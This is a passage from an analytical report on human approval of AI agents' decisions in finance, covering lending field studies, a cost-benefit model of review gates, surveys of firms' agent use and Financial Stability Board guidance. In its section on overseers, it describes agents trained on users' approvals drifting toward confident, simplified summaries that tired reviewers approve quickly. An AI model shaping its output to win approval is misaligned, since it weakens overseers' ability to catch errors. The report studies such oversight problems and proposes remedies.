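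A better experiment would have experts and agents write skill files for the same tasks, with the same software and the same time to test and revise their drafts. It would also include files that an agent drafted and an expert corrected, since many firms would probably work that way. Other agents would then use the files on new tasks without knowing who wrote them. If the experts' files still produced the best results, that would strongly support the thesis. If the corrected drafts did just as well, the results would support only the narrower claim that people should check the methods and take responsibility for them.

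This experiment would still not test the use of knowledge that is missing from the tasks. *FinSkillBench* mostly scores calculations from data that the agents can look up, but the pension fund's agents could not look up the employer's coming payment. To test the use of such knowledge, researchers would have to give some relevant facts only to the human approver and count how often those facts affected the decision.

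### How long a test of returns would have to be

None of the experiments can show whether agents will earn investors more over the long run. Zhu and Cai reviewed the public evidence on shares and cryptocurrencies up to the end of August 2026. They found no general AI method that had delivered lasting returns above a fair benchmark, after costs, through different market conditions and at a stated scale. They also found few audited records of agents or other AI systems trading real money. One study they cite, by Carlin and colleagues (2026), followed household portfolios that AI managed in real time. The portfolios could be concentrated without earning returns clearly different from what their risk would predict.

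The formula for *t* gives an idea of how much data a convincing test would need. To compare two agents, let *S* be the average yearly difference between their returns divided by the volatility of that difference. For *t* to reach 2, the test must last (2/*S*)² years. Turned round, the formula gives the smallest *S* that a test of a given length could detect:

| Length of test | Smallest detectable *S* |
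|---|---|
| One month, as in the live test by Zhao and colleagues | 6.9 |
| 119 trading days, as in *Inside the Trading Loop* | 2.9 |
| 27 months, as in the test by Miyazaki and colleagues | 1.3 |
| 16 years | 0.5 |

Suppose better skill files add one percentage point a year to a fund's return, and the difference in return between the fund with them and the fund without them has a volatility of two points. The improvement would be worth 10 million a year to a fund of 1 billion. But *S* would be 0.5, so distinguishing the improvement from luck would take about 16 years, even if markets behaved the same way throughout. The fund would replace its language model many times in those years, and each new model might use the files differently.

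## Evidence on whether human reviewers catch bad decisions

Much of the field evidence on whether people improve a machine's allocation decisions comes from lending, because lenders learn sooner than pension funds whether their decisions were good. They make thousands of separate decisions, and many loans fall due within a year or two. The models in these studies mostly produce a score or recommend an amount. An agent can also write a persuasive case for its proposal, so the results are only a partial guide to how well people will review agents.

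### Two ways to get a review wrong

Automation bias leads reviewers to approve bad proposals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes it from anchoring, in which people who see a recommendation before forming their own view become more likely to agree with it. An approver with automation bias may barely look at the evidence, while an anchored approver may study it carefully but check only whether the agent's figure is reasonable, not what figure they would have chosen themselves.

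People who switch from doing a task to watching a machine do it also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on around the decision. A trader who no longer places orders may forget that the fund already owns a lot of bank shares and so see no problem with buying more.

The second error often comes from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use machine advice even when it is good. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which doctors, judges and supply chain workers discounted machine advice, possibly with worse results. It also cites a study in which recruiters screened applicants badly because they trusted a capable AI too much. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might have helped the recruiters, but it could have made the other groups' decisions worse.

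### Lenders with a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment from December 2018, before today's AI agents existed. The experiment covered 428 companies that sell goods on credit and so lend to their customers. All of them subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit line. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider for adjusting the recommended line to reflect their expertise and private information.

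Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Nearly all of the benefit came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. For all other companies, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it.

Besides catching bad borrowers, the lenders moved credit toward customers with lower scores. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, keeping total lending about the same. Payment performance got worse among customers with many competing lenders. However, lenders with the slider saw a 68% larger increase in sales orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model was trained only to predict late payment, so an override can look like a mistake by that measure and still serve the company's wider aims.

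Lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Two months is also a short time to judge credit. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that people will catch errors in the hardest cases. In a randomised experiment in car lending, loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than loans underwritten by people. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex and risky ones. People in the experiment weren't reviewing the algorithm's decisions, but escalation triggers usually send complex and risky cases to people, who may judge them poorly unless they know something the algorithm doesn't.

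### Analysts as an input

Investment analysts seem to have some useful knowledge that an AI lacks. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. It predicted share returns better than most human analysts. People kept an advantage where institutional knowledge mattered, as with companies that were in financial distress or had many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. The AI did better when there was a large amount of clear information.

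The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. The combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, did better than the original model in most years, and made far fewer extreme errors, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023).

This work also predates today's agents, and no person in it approves anything, since a formula sets the weight of each forecast. It shows that analysts have useful knowledge, but not that they can tell when the machine is wrong. A fund could use their knowledge in the same way, by collecting people's estimates before the agent makes its proposal and combining them with the agent's own.

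### Loan officers with the final say

A Chinese small-business lender is a closer match to a human gate. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI model made loan decisions without human involvement. The company then brought people back, partly because a new 24% cap on its interest rates limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers. Now the model recommends whether to lend and on what terms. A randomly assigned loan officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and records the reasons.

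The working draft *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets of terms for about 18,500 loans approved in 2024. The AI's profit is an estimate of what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
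| Profit (yuan) | 13,377 | 13,153 |

The draft's introduction states that officers increased profit on average, but its results show a small decrease of about 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers improved on the AI's terms in 52% of cases, but their worst decisions lost much more than their best ones gained. Even after the researchers capped the extremes, the effect on profit ranged from −27% to +11% of the loan. A reviewer can therefore improve most decisions and still reduce profit overall. Chen and colleagues call the overall evidence inconclusive.

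Officers approved these loans even though the AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The sample leaves out applications that officers refused, so it can't count the bad loans they prevented. The profit comparison also seems to use the loan terms that the AI attached to its refusals, although refusing a loan would have earned nothing. The study is better evidence about when officers add value than about whether their review is profitable overall.

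Officers did better when they had learned something the model couldn't easily process. When their notes mentioned that a borrower's family would help, their contribution was higher by about 0.9% of the loan amount. They did worse when they came from the same hometown as the borrower, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, whose progress the company displays on a large screen. Their contribution was also lower at peak hours and around national holidays, which the researchers treat as signs of fatigue. These are correlations, but random assignment makes it less likely that some officers received worse applicants.

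Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, found a clearer benefit in a field experiment on loan applications, where people and algorithms working together made better decisions than either did alone. People and the algorithm disagreed more when they differed in how they made decisions, but this didn't improve the joint decisions. Reviewers were better at choosing when to disagree if the algorithm had contradicted itself. This suggests a simple way to help people who approve agents' work, by running the agent twice on the same question and showing them where the answers conflict.

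### Approval can add trust without adding quality

Yang and colleagues studied human review of machine-learning advice at one of Germany's largest savings banks. A model produced advice on investing in personal loans, and bankers reviewed it and had the final say. The bankers changed the advice considerably, but its average quality stayed about the same.

The researchers then gave customers money to invest and randomly assigned each one to receive either the AI's advice alone or the version the bankers had reviewed. Customers followed the reviewed advice more closely, especially for riskier investments. A third group, whose reviewed advice was labelled as coming from a human alone, followed it about as closely as customers who knew about the AI, so customers didn't seem to be crediting the combination of human and machine skills. A further online experiment suggested that emotional trust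 in the banker explained the effect.

Following the advice more closely made customers better off in this case. But a banker's approval would probably make bad advice more persuasive too. Trustees who read that "the investment committee has reviewed the agents' proposal" could likewise become less cautious, even if the review changed nothing important.

### When a gate pays

Requiring human approval is financially worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed the profits lost from rejected proposals plus the cost of review. Let *e* be the share of the agent's proposals that are bad, *d* the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops, and *L* the average loss from a bad proposal that goes ahead. Review then prevents an average loss of *e* × *d* × *L* per proposal.

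The reviewer also rejects some good proposals. Let *f* be the share of good proposals rejected, *G* the average profit lost on each, and *c* the cost of the time spent on one review. The gate pays if

*e* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *G* + *c*.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a bad loan loses 50,000, refusing a good one gives up 5,000, and a reviewer's time costs 200 an hour.

| | Bad proposals (*e*) | Bad ones stopped (*d*) | Good ones rejected (*f*) | Minutes per review | Net value per proposal |
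|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 4% | 60% | 5% | 30 | +860 |
| Hurried reviewer | 4% | 15% | 1% | 3 | +242 |
| Reviewer who distrusts the agent | 4% | 60% | 30% | 30 | −340 |
| Careful reviewer, better agent | 0.5% | 60% | 5% | 30 | −199 |

The gate with the careful reviewer saves 0.04 × 0.60 × 50,000 = 1,200 per proposal by stopping bad loans. It loses 0.96 × 0.05 × 5,000 = 240 by rejecting good ones and costs 100 in reviewer time, for a net gain of 860. The distrustful reviewer stops just as many bad loans but rejects so many good ones that the lender would be better off without the gate. A manager who counted only the bad loans stopped would rate the two reviewers equally.

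The last row shows that a gate can stop paying because the agent has improved. Rearranging the formula gives the break-even error rate:

*e* = (*f* × *G* + *c*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *G*).

For the careful reviewer this is 350/30,250, or about 1.2%. When the agent's error rate falls below that, the lender should consider reviewing only larger or riskier loans, for which *L* or *e* is higher. It might still keep the gate because the law requires one, or because it fears a rare, ruinous loss that an average doesn't show. If it fears such a loss, it should do the calculation separately for its largest loans.

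The detection rate *d* depends on what the reviewer knows, and falls when the reviewer relies on the agent's own sources. The formula also treats review as a choice between approving and rejecting, whereas the Chinese loan officers often changed the amount or the interest rate. When reviewers make such changes, the firm has to compare the value of each decision before and after the change. Wrongful rejections are particularly hard to measure in lending because a refused applicant has no loan to repay, whereas a fund can at least track what a rejected trade would have earned.

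### Two hundred proposals a day

In the table, the hurried reviewer adds some value, but few people could keep up even that pace. If an agent makes 200 proposals a day and each takes three minutes to review, the work takes ten hours, which is longer than a normal working day even without breaks or time to look up a source.

With an error rate of 4%, eight of the day's 200 proposals are bad, so the reviewer sees one about every 75 minutes. If the rate falls to 0.5%, the reviewer has to notice one bad proposal a day among 199 good ones. As the agent improves, the reviewer gets less practice at finding errors and has less reason to expect one.

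If the firm's reviewers spent half an hour on each case, as officers at the Chinese lender do, 200 proposals would take 100 hours, or one eight-hour day for 12 or 13 people. Officers at that lender approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, or about three per working day, not counting the applications they refused.

The ten hours the hurried reviewer spends on all 200 proposals would also be enough for 20 careful half-hour reviews. On the invented figures, the quick look stops 1.2 of the eight bad proposals. Careful review stops 60% of the bad proposals it covers, so it does equally well if the 20 selected cases include two of the eight. A random 20 would include 0.8 on average, so the triggers that select cases for review need to pick out bad proposals at two and a half times the random rate or better. That seems achievable if loan size or missing data helps predict risk at all.

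### Do agents make their overseers worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents reduces a reviewer's ability to catch bad decisions. The discussion so far has treated that ability as fixed.

One argument is that an agent produces plans, intermediate results and exchanges with other software faster than a person can follow them, while repeatedly asking for permission to continue. Users come to approve these requests without paying much attention. They also want the task finished, which gives them a reason not to look for problems. Over time, people who delegate the work get less practice and lose some of the skill they need to judge it, and beginners may never acquire that skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem as an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it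 fails.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced software developers who assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. An investment committee could make a similar mistake by assuming that a trade is sensible because it complies with the investment policy statement (IPS).

They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, or measure success by them, the agents may come to produce confident, simplified summaries that tired people approve quickly, even if nobody intends this. A fund that adjusted its agents to raise the committee's approval rate would run the same risk.

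The claims about workload are convincing, but the evidence of lasting harm is weaker. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from software development, users' own reports and an essay-writing experiment that measured brain activity. To show that oversight itself makes people worse at catching errors, researchers would need to measure how many errors the same approvers catch before and after months of working with an agent.

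The Chinese lender's history suggests how a loss of skill could affect finance. When it brought people back after more than two years of automated decisions, it hired experienced loan officers from other institutions. If every lender had automated for long enough, few experienced loan officers would be left to hire.

One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than authorising actions within a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that people won't adapt.

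Better explanations and tools may help reviewers catch bad decisions, but explanations can also be wrong and can themselves anchor a reviewer. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) offer some evidence that explanations can help. In their field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, evaluators made significantly better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The information may have given them something to check the explanations against.

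The third objection is that people won't need to oversee agents once the agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' preferences won't produce them if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers. Even an agent with the right goals can lack a fact that only people know, such as the employer's payment to the pension fund.

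### Remedies for rubber-stamping

The lending studies provide field evidence on giving reviewers better information and on changing what their employer rewards. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that the loan officers studied by Wang and colleagues made better decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. However, the experiment's four conditions varied how much information people had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons, so it is stronger evidence for giving reviewers grounds to disagree than for telling them to be critical. Telling reviewers to disagree more often could produce the distrustful reviewer in the table.

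The second remedy had mixed results. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly assessing its officers on the quality of the loans they approved as well as the number. Afterwards, soft information added more value and conflicts of interest did less damage, but fatigue and algorithm aversion did more. The comparison covers one company before and after the change, with no control group, but it suggests that a firm that holds reviewers accountable for bad outcomes should also limit their caseloads.

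Ang and colleagues want committee members to respond in writing to each deviation flagged in the board memo. The Chinese loan officers already had to give written reasons, and when they wrote long comments, their contribution was higher by about 0.5% of the loan amount. But people probably write more when they know more, so requiring longer comments might not increase their contribution. Neither study tests the effect of requiring written responses. The responses would also cover only the deviations the agents flag.

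Asking reviewers for **their own estimate first** addresses anchoring directly. Before opening the memo, each committee member could write down the equity weight they would choose and anything they know about money coming in or going out. Asking about money might well have brought up the employer's payment. The written estimates would also make it possible to measure how far the agent's proposal moved each member. Yang and colleagues measured the influence of advice this way, by having customers make an initial decision before they saw any. Since every customer did so, the experiment can't show whether deciding first improved their final decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the practice but did not test it, and they note that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

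**Seeded errors** are known mistakes that a firm plants among real proposals to see whether reviewers notice them. They are most useful for measuring *d*. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the best estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%, so a firm needs many planted errors to compare individual reviewers. Planted errors might also keep people alert when the agent rarely makes real ones. They have to resemble the agent's actual mistakes, and software must block any that a reviewer approves before they become trades. Mitchell and colleagues include seeded errors in their list but don't test them. They suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews.

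With **fewer but larger gates**, the agent would finish a related set of actions and present them together. The arithmetic on review time supports this, and a committee that sees a month's trades at once can notice when small ones add up. Mitchell and colleagues propose batch review for similar reasons, again without a trial. But one bad trade could get through among 30 good ones because nobody wants to hold up the whole batch. Letting approvers reject single items would reduce that pressure, but the software would then need to recalculate the rest of the portfolio, because a rejected sale may leave too little cash for the remaining purchases.

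## Surveys and cases from firms that use agents

The lending studies measured how well people review decisions at a few firms. Surveys give a rough idea of how many firms use agents and leave people in charge of the decisions. The best recent survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Most of the firms that answered the survey's detailed questions use agents, but very few let them move money.

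### What UK firms let agents do

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey of 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, of which 86% said they used AI. Only 105 firms completed the full version, which asked about agents in detail. Of those, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The paper also breaks down the results by authority. The numbers of firms in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

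| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so many firms have agents at several levels.

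The 2% figure, which press coverage has concentrated on, probably understates how much agents do without a person approving each action. An agent that trades freely within preset limits, like the autonomous one in the pension fund example, could fall in the second row.

When asked about specific uses, firms reported using agents mostly for office productivity and coding. About 16% use them to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either do so or plan to. No more than 9% use or plan to use agents for any one sensitive task, such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers. That is about nine firms per task, so much of the rule-bound activity must involve other tasks.

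These categories show who has authority but not who supplies the knowledge. The 44-agent pipeline would count as decision support because people approve the portfolio, but so would an agent that only looks up bond yields. A firm could therefore give the most cautious answer and still depend on agents for nearly everything its committee knows about a proposal.

### How far the figures can be trusted

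Two firms out of 105 is about 2%, but with so few firms the 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 6.7% even if the sample were random. The sample wasn't random, because participation was voluntary and open to all firms, as Whittaker (2026) explained in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* when the survey opened. Firms interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, and a firm with poorly controlled agents had an obvious reason not to tell its regulator.

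The 80% also covers only the 105 firms in the full survey. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions the 196 firms and then gives the 80% as a share of "survey respondents". Nobody knows how many of the other 91 firms have agents. The share among all respondents is 43% if none of them do, and 86% if every firm that uses AI also has agents.

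The percentages also count every firm equally, whatever its size. According to Lewis Silkin, ten respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms considered highly material. One large bank giving an agent authority to lend could matter more than twenty small firms doing so, but it would barely change the percentages.

Comparisons with earlier years also need care. The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024. If more large banks took part this time, the share could have risen without any firm changing its use of AI. The figures for generative AI are even harder to compare. In 2026 it made up 56% of AI *systems*, each of which can serve several uses. The 2024 figure of 17% was the share of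 *use cases* that relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI.

With that caution, the earlier surveys give a rough check on how well firms' plans predict adoption. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used AI and another 10% planned to within three years, a total of 85%. Two years later, 86% used it. In the 2022 survey, 58% used AI and 14% planned to, a total of 72%, and by the 2024 survey 75% used it. If anything, adoption has slightly exceeded firms' plans. The same may be true of the 9% for trading and payments, although adopting AI is a much smaller step than letting an agent spend money.

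### Approving a system that someone else built

In the full survey, 94% of firms have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% have a central forum for AI governance or model risk. Human approval was also common, but Lewis Silkin lists it among the controls that firms apply before a system goes live, which seems to mean approving the system rather than each decision it makes. Only about half the firms reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. A firm that approves an agent carefully and then stops watching it could easily miss the kind of drift that Aldridge and Krawciw's monitor is designed to detect.

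Firms also understand the systems they buy much less than the ones they build. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Yet outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. For these, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. A firm that relies on the supplier in this way probably could not own a method embedded in the supplier's system.

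Suppliers are also concentrated, with the three largest providers of access to models accounting for 54% of the relationships that firms reported. This is weak support for Sury's worry about crowding, because the count includes models that firms use for coding or customer messages, and two firms can get different models from the same provider.

Some firms doubt that they can realistically understand a model's inner workings. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three private meetings in late 2025 where people from banks and insurers said that their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as agents spread. They also questioned keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. That is a reasonable alternative for fast, repetitive decisions if firms build it, but only about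 half of the surveyed firms reported ongoing monitoring.

### Why other surveys find more autonomy

Other surveys give a very different impression. According to CIO Dive, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that, for each of five types of AI, 54% to 59% of 3,600 business managers said their teams' AI could work without routine review or approval.

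Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definition of autonomy. The managers' survey grouped AI that "can act within defined rules without routine review" with AI that completes whole processes without human approval. The UK regulators counted rule-bound action separately. If the 46% of UK firms with rule-bound agents are all among the 80% that have deployed agents, they make up 58% of that group, which is close to the managers' figures. The match may be partly coincidence, since the managers came from seven industries in several regions and were describing all kinds of AI, including chatbots and predictive models. Even so, "2%" and "more than half" could both describe firms that behave in much the same way.

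EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Agents can make or approve material business decisions at 41% of their organisations and initiate financial transactions at 21%. Financial transactions include routine invoice payments as well as investments, so the 21% is weak evidence about capital allocation. In the past year, 99% of the organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss. That figure includes mistakes that the organisation blocked before they had any effect, and EY didn't measure how serious any of the incidents were.

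EY also found that only 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. Among organisations whose agents had taken an incorrect action, 77% of this group said they had stopped every such action in time, compared with 62% of the others. The real difference could be larger, since organisations that don't monitor their agents may not know about the errors they missed. In this group, 54% were willing to let agents carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. EY notes that its results are only correlations. Good monitoring may make leaders comfortable with removing approval steps, or organisations that want to remove them may invest in monitoring first.

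All these surveys record what people believe or are willing to admit. Among the companies in the managers' survey that had moved quickly on AI, 25% reported losing track of what their AI was doing or what it had permission to do, or losing control of it. A manager in that position can't reliably say how much autonomy the agents have. Similarly, 45% of managers believed that their staff used AI output without checking it, and those staff might well be the people officially listed as human reviewers.

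### Policies and working controls

Aldridge and Krawciw ran an informal LinkedIn poll in which 88% of the finance professionals who responded had no operational governance framework for agents, though nearly all knew that agents were in use somewhere in their firm. They conclude that firms lack workable controls rather than awareness. Anyone could vote, so people frustrated with their employer's controls may have been more likely to respond, and several votes could have come from the same firm. The 88% therefore can't be treated as a share of firms.

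Their second source is firmer than the poll because anyone can check it. Investment advisers registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission file a public document, Form ADV, describing their business. Aldridge and Krawciw looked at 75 large money managers whose filings disclosed the use of AI, and found that 24 of them, or 32%, reported a formal governance policy. But this figure measures disclosure more than control, because a manager may have a policy that it doesn't mention in its filing, and the 75 exclude managers that use AI without disclosing it.

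It is possible for 94% of UK firms to have AI policies while 88% of finance professionals see no framework for agents. The respondents were different, and a general AI policy is much easier to produce than a working process for supervising agents. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft that asked 300 banking leaders in 31 countries about both policy and process. It found that 26% of the banks had no dedicated policy on AI model risk, so roughly three-quarters presumably had one. Yet only 18% had fully operational governance built into their processes, only 19% monitored models for drift in real time, and 42% had no defined kill switch for a model that crosses its limits.

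The same survey found that 76% of banks expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. This is compatible with the 9% in the UK survey, which looked only one year ahead, but it is a much bolder forecast than the UK answers would suggest. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI products to banks, so a survey that shows rapid adoption and weak controls suits them. The survey also found that 63% of the banking leaders would accept a model they couldn't see into if it performed better than one they could explain, which is the most worrying answer for anyone who relies on human approval. An approver who can't find out why a model recommends a loan can still refuse the loan, but only based on what they know from other sources.

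### Who decides at individual firms

Public accounts of individual firms give little detail. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by the Financial Times. This rule covers only the final decision. A firm could follow it while using an agent to find the idea, estimate the return, size the position and prepare the order, or while using only a chatbot that summarises news for a trader.

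*Keeping control when tools can act*, from the international asset manager Robeco, describes the steps before the decision more fully. Its example is a team that invests in companies linked to a long-term theme. People define the objective. An agent gathers company filings, market commentary and policy documents, removes duplicates, flags inconsistencies, and drafts a memo that links each factual claim to its source. The analyst then spends less time gathering material and more time challenging the argument, and a person makes the portfolio decision. Robeco calls this "governed delegation".

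This is close to the division of labour that Sury recommends, but Robeco presents it as something a team *might* do. It gives no figures on how its own teams work or whether their decisions improved. The agent would also have some influence over what the analyst knows, because it selects and tags the material.

Failures are no better documented. Aldridge and Krawciw examine three real cases: a trading strategy that uses a language model to process news, an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong information, and a $45 billion fund where people chose the investments. The fund had to sell its holdings to cut its borrowing, so keeping people in charge of allocation didn't protect it from a very large loss. The Chinese small-business lender still provides a more detailed record of agents proposing and people deciding than any of the large investment firms, even though its model isn't an agent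 in the full sense.

### What an investor can ask a fund manager

A pension fund that gives money to an outside manager can't see how the manager uses agents, so it has to ask. Robeco proposes four tests for any AI-assisted output, with stricter standards when more depends on the result. The last column applies the tests to the proposal to move 50 million from equities to bonds.

| Test | What it asks | In the pension fund example |
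|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Can someone trace the important claims to real sources? | Do the bond yields and forecasts match the original data? |
| Stability | Does the conclusion survive changes in assumptions or wording? | Would the agent still propose 5% if it expected slightly higher equity returns? |
| Permissioning | What may the system access, produce or trigger? | May it send the orders, or only prepare them? |
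| Accountability | Who owns the process and signs off the result? | Has the investment committee approved the shift and recorded why? |

The stability test looks especially useful because it takes little effort to run and models do fail it, as ChatGPT did when Dhar and Sedoc reworded their question. But the proposal to sell equities could pass all four tests even if nobody mentioned the employer's coming payment. Every claim in the memo could be true and well sourced, and the committee could follow the proper approval process. The stability test would reveal the omission only if someone thought to vary the fund's expected cash flows.

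Robeco also lists questions for investors to ask managers. They cover where the manager uses AI, whether each use is live or a trial, and which decisions it influences. They also cover whether the AI drafts, recommends or executes, where a person must approve, and what happens after an error. The most revealing question is probably whether the manager can reconstruct the data, assumptions, outputs and human approvals behind an important process. An investor can pick a past decision and ask to see the record, which a firm with only a written policy would struggle to produce.

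The list comes from a firm that itself sells investment management, and a manager with good documentation could answer every question well without showing that its approvers catch mistakes. An investor could add some questions that are harder to answer with a policy document:

- In the past year, how many of the agents' proposals did people reject or change, and how did those cases turn out?
- How many proposals does each approver handle in a day?
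- Do approvers record their own view before they see the agent's?
- What information do approvers have that the agent doesn't?
- Has the firm ever planted errors to test its reviewers, and how many did they find?

A manager may not have these numbers. If it has never counted rejections, the investor at least learns that the manager doesn't know whether its approval step works. A low rejection rate would need a follow-up question, since it can indicate rubber-stamping.

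## What financial supervisors expect of human approval

Financial supervisors can demand a firm's records and order changes to its approval process, whereas an investor who doubts the process can ask questions or move their money elsewhere. Firms therefore have a strong reason to find out what supervisors consider adequate. Supervisors explain most of this in guidance. A firm doesn't break the law simply by departing from guidance, but it may have to explain why at the next inspection.

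*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), gives the fullest guidance on approving what agents do. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters. It published a draft on 10 June and the final version on 15 October, after a public consultation.

Both versions contain 12 voluntary practices. The draft presents them as a menu, not as an international standard or a replacement for local law. A small firm, or one that uses AI only for minor tasks, can adapt them or apply only the relevant ones. Even so, the draft strongly encourages boards to refer to them, and the law firm Skadden expects them to influence how supervisors work, according to its briefing *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The American Bankers Association has encouraged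 US banking agencies to draw on the draft, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers improvements for FSB’s ‘sound practices’ in AI adoption* (2026). Supervisors could therefore raise the practices when they inspect a bank.

### Ability, authority and incentive

Practice 10 of the draft, on oversight, calls for "appropriate and effective human oversight". The appropriate level depends on five factors: how much rests on the AI's output, how risky the use is, how autonomous the AI is, how complex it is, and how well people can explain it. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final version keeps all five.

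According to the FSB draft, overseers need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene" to be effective. This overlaps with Zhu and Cai's test, which requires a decision right and enough time to use it. The FSB adds ability and incentive, but the draft's practice on oversight sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't specify what should happen if nobody answers.

The draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. The Chinese small-business lender tried something similar when it began assessing loan officers on loan quality, with mixed results. The draft also calls on firms to record when people override the AI, look for patterns, and use them to improve both the AI and the review process. This is sensible as long as developers don't train the agent simply to avoid overrides, which would create the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues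 warn about.

The draft lists six common forms of oversight. The last column gives examples from capital allocation, but only the loan appeal example comes from the FSB.

| Form | What people do | Example in capital allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | A committee approves each change in a fund's target weights |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors the system | Credit staff examine loans that a monitoring model flags |
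| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A trader takes over when the agent has low confidence in a price |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy to allow and set the limits | A board writes the investment policy statement (IPS) |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or restrict it in stages | A risk officer blocks new orders but lets the agent cancel old ones |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the outcome | A refused borrower asks for a review |

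The draft pairs human-in-command oversight with highly autonomous systems, and gives agents as the example. So the FSB expects someone to have decided in advance which of an agent's actions need approval, but does not expect a person to approve all of them.

### From a value threshold to risk-based triggers

For agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the FSB draft suggests three controls. A firm can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It can deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction. This leaves the agent at Han's "recommend" level. The firm can also keep an audit trail.

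According to CNA, the final report calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval and describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. This mainly gives more weight to an idea already in the draft. The draft's long list of things firms might do included human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope that people had given the agent.

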